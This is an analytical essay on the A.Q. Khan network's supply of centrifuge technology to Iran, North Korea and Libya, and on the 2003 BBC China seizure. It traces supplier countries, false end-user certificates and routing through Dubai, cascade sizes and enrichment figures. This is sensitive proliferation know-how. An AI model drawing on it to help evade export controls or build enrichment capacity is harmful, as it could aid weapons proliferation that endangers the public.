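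The P-1 parts Iran had bought were of poor quality, whatever their origin. Iran told the IAEA that it held up to ten meetings with the middlemen between 1996 and 1999 to complain about the parts and get answers to technical questions. In 2005 it still insisted that nobody had discussed the design of the P-2, a better machine, at these meetings. Two years later it said that the network had handed over a full set of P-2 drawings in Dubai in 1996 as compensation for the bad parts. Key members of the network confirmed this.

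### What Iran built from them

Iran had trouble making reliable P-1s until the end of the 1990s. It then bought vacuum equipment, high-strength aluminium and special steel abroad, and had components made in domestic workshops, most of which belonged to military industrial organisations. It also built an enrichment plant at Natanz, where the IAEA counted 18 cascades of 164 machines each in November 2007, or 2,952 in total. The network's 500 sets could have supplied at most about a sixth of these machines.

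In Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), the journalist Gordon Corera describes how a British inspector, Trevor Edwards, immediately recognised Iran's centrifuges. Edwards had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, and the parts matched the models he remembered to the millimetre. Iran's cascades had 164 machines, close to the 168 in the network's drawing, which suggests that its engineers had also started from that layout.

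Iran was slower with the P-2. It says it did no work on the drawings until 2002 because it could not yet make such a machine. The IAEA found no credible sign that it had acquired P-2s or their parts before then. That year Iran hired a private company to build a modified version. The owner found nearly everything he needed in Iran except bearings, oils and magnets. He imported 150 magnets, but suppliers cancelled his orders for tens of thousands more. Even with complete drawings and a domestic workshop, Iran still depended on foreign suppliers for these items.

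Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network. Daniel Salisbury is less sure. In *AQ Khan Redux* (RUSI, 2023), he cites research questioning whether a determined state needs a supplier like Khan, and notes that Iran relied heavily on its own illicit buying. The record up to 2007 supports Albright and Hinderstein on the design, since nothing in it suggests that Iran had a working centrifuge design of its own. But Iran took about twenty years to get from the first drawings to 3,000 machines, and did most of that work itself. It has since developed its own centrifuges, with at least four generations and ten models by Salisbury's count.

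### Iran's programme after the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the Isfahan plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they never got there. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

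Iran's uranium is a more urgent concern than its machines. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Very little enrichment would remain, because a plant that reaches 60 percent has already removed about 988 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and has to remove only about four more to reach 90 percent. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify it since the June 2025 strikes. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels.

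A second war began on 28 February 2026 and also included strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November. Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges it still has. The bombs may have destroyed most of them, but Iran has been making its own for more than twenty years.

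### North Korea: a few samples

North Korea received much less hardware. Pakistan and North Korea had traded conventional arms since the 1970s, and serious cooperation on missiles seems to have started with Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto's visit to Pyongyang in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Both governments at first denied that Pakistan had supplied any nuclear technology. Musharraf dropped the denial in August 2005, when he told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that Khan had passed on centrifuges, "parts and complete". He did not remember how many, according to *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea*, an Arms Control Wonk blog post that quotes the interview.

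Pakistan's figures for the centrifuges sent to North Korea have varied. In September 2005 Musharraf said "probably a dozen", according to AFP's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005). He wrote "nearly two dozen" in his memoir the next year. In 2008 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning, told reporters that Khan's network had sent a dozen in 2000 and one several years earlier, AFP reported. Salisbury gives around two dozen, plus measuring equipment. Foreign investigators could not check any of this with Khan because Pakistan did not let them question him.

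Two dozen P-1s would need more than 80 years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, so North Korea can only have wanted them as samples to copy. American officials told *The New York Times* that a dozen would have been enough for that. Albright and Hinderstein believe that Khan also supplied designs and a list of potential suppliers. The list would have helped North Korea in the same way that knowing Urenco's suppliers had helped Khan. Musharraf was unsure whether Khan had also sent uranium hexafluoride, but thought one or two cylinders would make no difference.

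It is less clear what Pakistan got in return. One common account is that Pakistan was short of money and traded enrichment technology for North Korean missiles. Khan denied part of this in 2008, saying that after the 1999 Kargil conflict with India the government had tried to return some North Korean missiles to avoid paying, but kept and paid for them after he intervened, according to Fox News (2015). His account covers one purchase at most. Musharraf's memoir mentions a plane chartered to collect missiles from North Korea that was also supposed to carry "irregular" cargo for Khan, though a search found nothing. If the story is true, the two trades shared transport, which is equally consistent with a government swap and a private sideline.

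Khan and Musharraf also disagreed about what the army knew. In an interview carried by CBS News (*Khan*), Khan said the army had "complete knowledge" of a shipment of used P-1 centrifuges on a North Korean plane in 2000. Musharraf's spokesman called this a lie, and Kidwai also denied it.

North Korea denied everything. Selig Harrison, an American writer who had visited the country ten times, argued in The Washington Post's *What A.Q. Khan Knows* (2008) that either Musharraf or Kim Jong Il was lying, and that the disarmament talks would probably collapse unless somebody found out which. Two years later North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern-looking hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The hall disproved North Korea's earlier claim that it had no centrifuge programme, but did not prove where the design had come from.

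### What North Korea has built since

Nearly all of those 2,000 centrifuges must have come from somewhere other than Khan's shipments. Pollack's *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes* presents evidence, including photographs of at least three generations of machines for shaping metal tubes, that North Korea set out to make crucial centrifuge parts itself. Salisbury adds that it bought extensively abroad through its own channels. Khan's samples probably saved North Korea years of design work, but outsiders don't know how many because they don't know how far its engineers had got before the samples arrived.

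The programme is now growing quickly. In September 2026 the IAEA said that a new enrichment building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, could hold up to 28 cascades, and that an annex at a second site, Kangson, had started operating, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The new building would hold about 4,600 centrifuges if its cascades were the size of Iran's in 2007. By late October North Korea had also finished the outside of an extension to its original Yongbyon plant, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), which names Kusong as a third site. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four facilities were running every day, according to the Associated Press's *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, IAEA chief says*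 (2026).

These are counts of buildings. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published material, such as state media photographs. Grossi said in April that output was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, though he expected a significant increase in capacity, according to Euronews (2026). Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, calls the country's status as a nuclear power "absolute".

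### Iraq, and weaker evidence about other countries

Khan approached Iraq in late 1990, shortly after Saddam Hussein seized Kuwait and the United Nations imposed an embargo. According to Albright and Hinderstein, he offered to help Baghdad make centrifuges and design nuclear weapons. The embargo had left Iraq with few other sellers, but it had also made Iraq wary of anyone willing to sell. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, because Pakistan was an American ally, so they asked for a sample. IAEA inspectors discovered the offer in the mid-1990s, and the Iraqis told them that nothing had arrived.

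The evidence about other countries is much thinner. Albright and Hinderstein report that Egypt probably turned down an offer and that Saudi Arabia may have received one. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that Khan's middlemen had offered help to Syria but never delivered any. Syria later got a nuclear reactor from North Korea, and Israel bombed it in 2007 before it was finished. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network* cites a 2011 magazine article by Pollack that names India, Pakistan's main enemy, as a fourth customer. If that is correct, neither religion nor patriotism limited whom the network would supply.

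Much of the remaining suspicion comes from Khan's travels. He visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, including Afghanistan while Al Qaeda was based there. A visit is weak evidence of a sale, and Albright and Hinderstein treat a link to Al Qaeda only as a suspicion.

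## How was Libya's order made and shipped across so many countries?

Iran and North Korea took designs, samples and some parts from the Khan network and did most of the manufacturing themselves. Libya had too few engineers and factories for that, so it ordered a complete enrichment plant. The core of the order was 10,000 P-2 centrifuges (called L-2s in the IAEA's Libya reports, where the P-1 is the L-1). Each machine had roughly a hundred components, so the centrifuges alone required about a million parts. The order also included the pipes, pumps and power supplies to run them.

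### From a rejected offer to 10,000 centrifuges

Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The senior official who met him thought the work would require more skilled people and industry than Libya had, and Libya declined. It was already trying to develop a centrifuge with help from another foreign expert, who left in 1992 without having built a working one.

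Libya and Khan resumed talks in 1989. In January 1991 Libya received P-1 design documents and some components, and felt that it had paid too much for them. Much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, which Libya attributes mainly to the 1992 United Nations embargo. According to Iranian scientists cited by the IAEA, some of it went to Iran instead.

Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1s and most of the components for another 200. Two P-2s followed in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000.

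Libya at first told the IAEA only about the dealings from 1995 on. The IAEA learned of the contacts before 1995 only in 2007, from members of the network, and Libya then supplied the 1984 date. Crail writes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions mattered only for the chronology. B.S.A. Tahir, the Dubai businessman who managed the order for Khan, remembered Libya making contact in 1997 and meeting Khan in Istanbul that year.

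An offer as early as 1984 is another sign that surplus centrifuges did not start the trade. But the evidence for the early meetings is fairly weak, because Libya had few documents from those years and the IAEA relied largely on interviews.

### Who made what

The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or people made or shipped goods for Libya: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Britain and France are not on the list, although the network's Malaysian factory used machine tools from both.

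Albright and Hinderstein write that the network chose each workshop according to the part it wanted and the materials and machines needed to make it. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police adds that the network used suppliers in several countries to blur the origin of the parts.

The aluminium housing for the P-2's motor took a particularly long route. A Malaysian company bought the metal from a dealer in Singapore and had it sent to Switzerland, where a firm cut it into housings. A workshop in Turkey installed the motors, and the finished parts went to Libya. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), published by Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, includes a delivery note for the metal.

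Most routes ran through Dubai. Workshops sent their products there under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them for Libya, according to Albright and Hinderstein.

| Place | Main contribution | Progress by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 20 assembled P-1s and two sample P-2s | Delivered |
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts for the P-2 | Some delivered, some seized on the way |
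| Turkey | Motors, power supplies and ring magnets | At least partly delivered |
| South Africa | Piping and equipment to feed in and draw off the uranium gas | Finished but never shipped |
| Spain and Italy | Machines for a workshop in Libya | Delivered |

Tahir coordinated the manufacturing and handled much of the money. He told the police that the network was loose, with no rigid hierarchy. The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, were among his most important partners. Friedrich Tinner, who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, arranged for companies in Europe to make valves and other parts and for those parts to reach Dubai. His son Marco's company supplied machine tools for the Malaysian factory, where Friedrich's other son, Urs, supervised production.

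The Tinners also gave Libya technical data and training, according to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023), which draws on Swiss court records. *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* (Albright and Rietz) reports that all three pleaded guilty in September 2012.

### 300 tonnes of aluminium

In 2001 Tahir considered making the aluminium parts in Turkey. He later chose Scomi Precision Engineering, a new subsidiary of a Malaysian oil services group, and told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Scomi Precision's factory in Shah Alam had about 30 permanent staff and made precision parts for cars and other machinery.

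The metal came from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German dealer, which had bought it from suppliers in Europe and Russia. The Malaysian police counted 300 tonnes of bars and tubes in two grades that no government controlled. Urs Tinner recommended the purchase, and nobody at Scomi had reason to question it.

Some of what Scomi bought from Bikar was subject to export controls. A June 2002 invoice published by the Institute for Science and International Security lists tubes of a stronger aluminium alloy for P-1 rotors. Such tubes are on dual-use lists and usually need a licence. Another company near Scomi made the tubes into rotors.

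Tinner was careful about quality. Around March 2002, Bikar asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes the broker had delivered were poor, and Scomi sent 15 drawings of the tubes to support the complaint. Tinner has since said he falsified some centrifuge parts, but the institute thinks this complaint suggests he still wanted good parts in early 2002.

Scomi machined the aluminium into 14 kinds of part, according to its records, though elsewhere the police report says 12. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the factory made 15 percent of all components meant for Libya, which is consistent with a machine that has about a hundred different components. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time).

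Four consignments went to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. There may have been a fifth. A delivery note from August 2002 is addressed to a different Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, and Tinner had the goods redirected to a third.

Tahir then put five containers on a ship to Libya, and the authorities seized them in the Italian port of Taranto in October 2003. The containers held 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the P-2s Libya had ordered. Although the network may have normally repackaged goods in Dubai, the wooden boxes still carried Scomi's logo, an obvious clue to where the casings came from.

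### What people in Malaysia knew

Scomi's staff thought they were making oil and gas parts for a customer in Dubai. Tinner took back each drawing once they had finished the part and deleted the copies on the factory's computers, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

The police concluded that Scomi's management did not know what the parts were for, and that only Tahir and Tinner knew of any arrangements to send them on to Libya. That conclusion calls for some caution because the prime minister's son co-owned the company that made the parts, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006). Albright and Hinderstein also write that Scomi's owners seemed unaware of the network, but they rely on the same police investigation.

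The police showed photographs of the seized goods to experts at Malaysia's atomic energy licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who could not positively identify them as centrifuge parts. The licensing board wrote that the parts could fit into "many industrial or home components" and that nobody could tell what device they belonged to without seeing much more of the assembly.

The Malaysian experts had only photographs of separate pieces to examine. Trevor Edwards, the British inspector who recognised Iran's centrifuges at once, had worked on the European originals. Most customs officers would have been in the same position as the Malaysians.

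### The plant in South Africa

The piping that would link the centrifuges was a large, complicated system whose purpose was harder to disguise, so the network needed a different kind of supplier. It found one in South Africa, where engineers from the apartheid government's nuclear programme now ran private firms.

Gerhard Wisser, managing director of Krisch Engineering, told the police that Tahir approached him at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir wanted "certain pipe work systems", which he said were for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates, and offered a $1 million commission to anyone who could find a manufacturer. Wisser said he "couldn't quite believe it", but he was going through a costly divorce and wanted the money. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reconstructs the deal from his statements and other records.

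He recruited Johan Meyer, an old acquaintance from the nuclear programme who owned Tradefin Engineering. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and had Wisser pass on messages by telephone.

The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer one of his engineers, Daniel Geiges, to improve them. By May 2003 a two-storey steel system stood in an open area of the factory, where any visitor could see it. After testing it, Meyer's firm took it apart and packed it into 11 freight containers, in the order the buyers would need to open them. The head of South Africa's counter-proliferation office estimated that it weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million.

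It is unclear how many centrifuges the system was meant to serve. The Los Angeles Times gives 1,000, but the South African charge sheet, as reported by the Mail & Guardian, gives 5,832. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) reports that Libya told inspectors its engineers had studied a full set of equipment for 10,000 P-2s in another African country. The charge sheet's figure is the most precise and close to Libya's original order of 5,000. The equipment was still in Meyer's factory when police raided it in September 2004, so nobody ever tried it with real centrifuges.

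Meyer admitted knowing that the system was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he did not know it was going to Libya. Two Arab visitors who came to inspect it said they were Egyptians. Wisser and Geiges said they had thought it was for water purification, which a magistrate found hard to believe given their experience in the nuclear industry. The network had drawn up a fake contract for water treatment plants in Jordan, signed by "Professor Tahir".

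In September 2007 Wisser pleaded guilty to making the equipment for Libya's centrifuge plant and trying to export it. He also agreed to the confiscation of 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand, according to the South African Government. He had earlier admitted to a commission of only one million euros.

### The missing rotors

Tradefin was also supposed to make the P-2's steel rotors. In late 2000, Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai sent it a special machine for shaping them. Meyer's lawyer said Tradefin gave up because it could not get the right steel in South Africa. Albright and Hinderstein write that it tried to make the rotors and failed. Tradefin sent the machine back to Dubai in December 2001, and American investigators later found it in Libya.

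The Los Angeles Times writes that the network then moved this part of the work to Malaysia. That can't be right for the P-2 rotors, since Scomi made only parts that do not spin. The machine's final destination suggests that the network may have expected Libya to make the rotors itself.

Libya had ordered a workshop for making centrifuge parts, called Project Machine Shop 1001, and received the equipment in late 2001. Tahir told the police that Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had set up Gulf Technical Industries, drew up the plans and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use a lathe. Griffin has denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

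Albright and Hinderstein say the workshop was originally meant to make spare parts and additional centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000. They think it might also have had to make any components the network could not supply. Rotors are the obvious candidate, but Libya had struggled for a decade to build a single working centrifuge and probably could not have made 10,000 rotors.

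### Bomb designs, uranium and the price

In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein believe Pakistan had received this information from China in the early 1980s. The documents include handwritten English notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers made fun of the rival Pakistani programme under Munir Ahmad Khan, so they probably worked for A.Q. Khan. The design appears to be for a Chinese missile warhead. It was too large for Libya's Scud missiles but would have fitted on Iranian and North Korean ones.

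Libya said it had not checked whether the weapon documents were credible, which surprised the IAEA given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. But after visiting military workshops and research institutes, the agency found no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not have made the components. The agency was more worried about copies, because members of the network had other weapon documents, some more up to date than one found in Iran. Much of the network's sensitive information was also electronic, which made it easy to pass on.

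Libya also needed uranium hexafluoride to feed into the centrifuges. It owned 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate but could not turn it into gas. A conversion plant it had bought from a Japanese company in the 1980s arrived without the equipment for that step. Libya discussed buying 20 tonnes of hexafluoride from the network and received about 2 tonnes, in three cylinders, in September 2000 and February 2001. Two tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride contain less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, probably too little for one bomb even if a plant could extract all of it.

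Investigators disagreed about where this material came from. According to the police report, Tahir said Khan had told him in about 2001 of a shipment by air from Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge* instead attributes the claim to American and British intelligence officers. The police also described the uranium as enriched, but when the IAEA tested samples, it found only natural uranium in two cylinders and depleted uranium in the third.

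The country that supplied Libya's sample P-2s, evidently Pakistan, confirmed that the two small cylinders had come with them. But each cylinder held only about 25 kilograms, and someone else could have produced the contents. The IAEA compared the impurities in the uranium with its records of material from known sources and found no match. By 2008 it had traced the cylinders' route but still could not determine where the uranium originally came from.

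Libya paid about $100 million, by the best available estimate. The Los Angeles Times gives that figure for ten years of sales. Fox News' *Energy Dept. Displays Libyan Nuke Equipment* reports that a White House spokesman said the network had received "at least $100 million". The spokesman added that the network's finances were deliberately complex and that the government did not have a complete picture. Tahir told German investigators that he had handled $85 million from Libya.

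Little of this money seems to have gone to the two best-known manufacturers. Scomi's order was worth $3.4 million, and Wisser said Meyer had received 38 million rand, about $6 million at the exchange rate the Mail & Guardian used. Other suppliers had to be paid too, but Khan and his middlemen could still have made large profits.

### What Libya had in December 2003

When Libya gave up its weapons programme on 19 December 2003, it had two complete P-2 centrifuges, one of which was unusable for enrichment because it lacked the coating that protects against corrosion by uranium hexafluoride, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*.

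Parts for the other P-2s had been arriving in large quantities for a year. The network had found suppliers for bases, motors, magnets and the devices that control the motors' speed, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004). But Libya had received no rotating parts except those in the two samples. Inspectors found the P-2 components and their supporting equipment in unopened boxes.

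Libya had got further with the P-1. It had tested single machines successfully and, in late 2000, had started installing three cascades of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. The cascades needed 92 machines, but Libya had only 20 complete ones, and the parts for 200 more had come without rotors or magnets. None of the cascades was finished when Libya moved the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons. The P-1 rotors made in Malaysia may have been meant to replace the missing ones, since the invoice for their aluminium dates from two months after the move.

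Libya's staff trained in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East on subjects such as welding, power systems and handling gas. Libya said the training included no practical work on assembling or running centrifuges.

Libya said it had never put uranium into its centrifuges, but inspectors found traces of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, on the equipment and on the floor of the P-1 test area. At least one P-1 casing had been in use until 1987 in the country that supplied it. After analysing centrifuge parts from Pakistan in 2005, the IAEA accepted that the traces had arrived on imported equipment.

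## How was the network found, and what did the 2003 seizure change?

American and British intelligence had had sources inside the network since about 2000, and they were following the shipload of centrifuge parts for Libya that was seized in October 2003. IAEA inspectors were separately tracing Iran's centrifuges to Pakistan. Libya had offered to give up its weapons programmes seven months before the seizure. The seizure gave the Americans and British physical evidence that they could show to other governments without revealing their sources. Short accounts of the network's end usually begin with the ship. The Washington Times (2007) misleadingly reported that Italian port officials found the parts during routine checks on suspicious cargo and that Muammar Qadhafi, Libya's leader, "immediately capitulated".

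### Sources inside the network

The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, began to notice in the late 1990s that Khan was doing something new, according to Corera. By about 2000 they understood his deal with Libya reasonably well. Albright and Hinderstein also date a partial penetration of the network to 2000. In April of that year the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for British ministers, linked Khan to enrichment equipment going to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By March 2002 it knew about Tahir, the base in Dubai and the production in Malaysia. Space Daily's 2004 summary of a report on the network dates the penetration of "at least one part" of it later, to early 2003, but that may refer to one particular source.

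American officials said little in public until Khan confessed on 4 February 2004. In 2003 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, had warned Congress about private nuclear brokers without naming anyone. The day after the confession, he said in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Tenet, 2004) that he had meant Khan. He also said that American spies had penetrated the network "through a series of daring operations over several years" and, with the British, had identified its front companies, agents, finances and factories. Bush added in *Remarks at the National Defense University* (Bush, 2004) that officers had shadowed members of the network and recorded their conversations, but neither man named a source.

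Both had a reason to emphasize this success. Most of Tenet's speech defended the CIA's record on Iraq, where investigators had not found the weapons the agency had expected. But evidence from Malaysia and Libya later confirmed much of what both had said about the network's suppliers and routes.

Journalists have named two possible sources for the tip about the ship. Gertz (2004), a national security reporter, writes that American agencies put Khan under electronic surveillance in 2000. He credits the breakthrough to an intercept about Khan and Tahir that the National Security Agency received in early October 2003. Kerr (2006), an arms control analyst, relays a report by the journalist Ron Suskind that the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner, the production supervisor at Scomi, and that Tinner told the agency about the shipment.

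Both could be true, but the October intercept was probably not the first warning. Bush said officers followed the parts from Malaysia to Dubai and watched workers there transfer them to the ship. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a press report, says the CIA had penetrated the factory and satellites tracked the cargo after it left Malaysia in August. A source at the factory would explain this early tracking better than a telephone call in October. Tinner left Scomi in the month of the seizure, which also fits this account, although he may simply have become nervous.

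The most detailed account of the CIA's methods comes from James Lawler, who worked there from 1980 to 2005 and now writes spy novels. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network* reports his interview with the Indian news agency ANI. Lawler said that in 1994 he got the job of infiltrating nuclear supply chains, and decided that to defeat proliferators he had to become one. The CIA set up front companies abroad that looked like ordinary vendors of nuclear-related components and sold equipment it had secretly tampered with. He said no more than ten people at headquarters worked exclusively on the mission.

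The account of the sabotage rests on the memory of one participant, Lawler, about two decades later. It is plausible, since a network that bought from so many workshops would not have found another supplier strange. But Tenet and Bush did not mention sabotage in their speeches, and The Statesman's article names no front company or doctored part. His memory is also unreliable on at least one point, the size of the Libyan cargo.

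### Iran's centrifuges lead to Pakistan

The IAEA traced the technology to Pakistan by a different route. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which Iran said was for studying the spread of deserts. Inspectors first went inside in February 2003 and saw a cascade of centrifuges and a much larger hall with room for about 50,000 more. According to Corera, the inspector Olli Heinonen asked his Iranian escort how they had managed it, and was told, "With information off the Internet." Heinonen did not believe him. His colleague Trevor Edwards recognised the Urenco design and realised that it must have come through Khan.

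In September 2003, a month before the seizure, the IAEA's board asked all countries to help resolve questions about Iran's purchases. Albright and Hinderstein read "all countries" as diplomatic code for Pakistan, and note that the questions arose independently of the Libyan case. The agency would therefore probably have kept pressing Pakistan even if the ship had reached Libya.

The IAEA would have been less likely to expose the whole network this way. Its evidence concerned drawings and machines that Iran had bought years earlier, and Pakistan might have blamed those purchases on an old leak. The agency also depended on governments for access to the middlemen. In early 2005, more than a year after the seizure, Malaysia had still not let it question Tahir.

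### The stop at Taranto

The BBC China was a German-owned cargo ship. In Dubai it took on several 40-foot containers that its manifest listed as full of used machine parts, according to Bush, and then sailed through the Suez Canal towards Libya. The American government asked the owner, BBC Chartering and Logistic, to help block the delivery. Gertz writes that the ship changed course for Italy with the company's cooperation and an American warship present.

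The ship made an unscheduled stop at the southern Italian port of Taranto on 4 October 2003. Salisbury's commentary for RUSI cites an account in which American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. American military trucks then took five containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. The governments kept the operation secret for some time.

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police later published a list of nine kinds of part from the containers, all made of aluminium:

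| Part | Number seized |
|---|---|
| Positioner | 10,549 |
| Flange | 4,525 |
| Casing | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 |
| Top end | 1,680 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 |
| Top spacer | 608 |
| Clamp holder | 400 |
| **Total** | **25,442** |

This is about 2.5 percent of the million parts needed for Libya's 10,000 centrifuges. There were enough casings for at most 2,208 machines, and there may have been enough of some other parts for far fewer. The list contains no rotors, the parts Libya most lacked. The police introduce the list as "several items", so the true total may be somewhat higher, but the list is still hard to reconcile with the "hundreds of thousands" of components that Lawler remembered.

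Libya also had similar parts already. By December 2003 it had received a considerable number of P-2 parts, "mainly casings", according to the Acronym Institute's summary of the IAEA's findings. Salisbury counts the seized cargo as the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory, so the first three had presumably arrived. Scomi's entire order cost only a small part of what Libya paid the network. If Libya had wanted to continue, it could have afforded to replace everything it lost at Taranto, provided the network could still find a factory to make the parts.

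### What got through

In May 2004 the IAEA reported that a container of P-2 components had "escaped the attention" of the authorities who seized the ship and had reached Libya in March, according to the Mail & Guardian. An expert familiar with the investigation told Reuters, in a story carried by Business Recorder, that the components came from Turkey through Dubai. Libya had already given up its programme when the container arrived, so it reported the container to the IAEA, and the parts left the country.

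Tahir had already told the Malaysian police that the ship was also carrying "aluminum casting and dynamo" from Gunas Jireh, a Turkish supplier, for Libya's machine shop, and that nobody had stopped these goods. They were probably in the container that turned up in March. Tahir's description does not quite match the IAEA's, but he may have meant the centrifuge motors that Turkish workshops were assembling for the network when he said "dynamo."

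If officials asked the captain for containers by number, they would have taken only the ones they already knew about. That could explain why they missed the Turkish goods. They seem to have had better sources in Malaysia than in Turkey.

Tahir also said that two weeks after the seizure he arranged for electrical cabinets and a voltage regulator to go through Dubai to Libya for another Turkish supplier, Selim Alguadis, and that they arrived without trouble. The Malaysian police called this "unusual" and urged scepticism about the action against the ship. Malaysia had an interest in saying so, because the publicity had focused on a Malaysian factory while Turkish goods went through. The police had only Tahir's word for the later delivery, but the IAEA's finding supports their complaint about the ship.

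Libya cooperated with inspectors, but the Arms Control Association reported in 2004 that the Libyans and foreign governments were having trouble accounting for all of the equipment, "despite apparent good-faith efforts".

### Was the seizure a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative?

In May 2003, five months before the seizure, Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments help one another stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. It is voluntary and has no formal structure. His officials soon claimed the BBC China seizure as one of its successes, in statements collected in Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. John Bolton,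 the under secretary of state for arms control, repeatedly said much the same. In May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, again credited the initiative but mistakenly said the cargo had come from North Korea.

John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, disagreed. He told Boese's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that the operation was "separate" from the initiative and had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was "in the spirit of" the initiative but not part of it.

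The administration then partly backed down. A few days after Wolf's remarks, Rice said only that the initiative had provided a "framework for action". Her spokesman said that other efforts had contributed and that the initiative had been at an early stage. But in August an article under Rice's name again called the seizure "an early success" of the initiative (Kerr 2005). Two former officials later implied the same in a newspaper article, according to the Arms Control Association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*. A fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists the BBC China among the initiative's successes.

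Wolf's version is more convincing because he was in a position to know and was not hostile to the initiative, which he called "very important" if governments made it work. His version also fits what Bush himself said about how intelligence officers identified the shipment.

Germany and Italy were both members of the initiative and cooperated quickly, which is the best argument for crediting it with the seizure. But Germany had intercepted shipments before the initiative existed, and the initiative gave neither country new legal powers. None of the officials Boese quotes says that either country would have refused without it. Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary of state, argued that any successful interdiction by member countries counted as a success for the initiative, but by that standard it could be credited with a seizure that its members would have made anyway.

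The initiative expanded in later years, but the seizure at Taranto is not good evidence that it worked. Governments could stop the BBC China because they knew its cargo from an informant or from eavesdropping.

### Did the seizure make Libya give up?

In March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq, Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, contacted British officials. According to Gertz, Kusa said Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles if Britain and the United States helped to end sanctions and normalise relations. Secret meetings in London followed, and in May Qadhafi met American and British officials in Tunisia. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its programmes.

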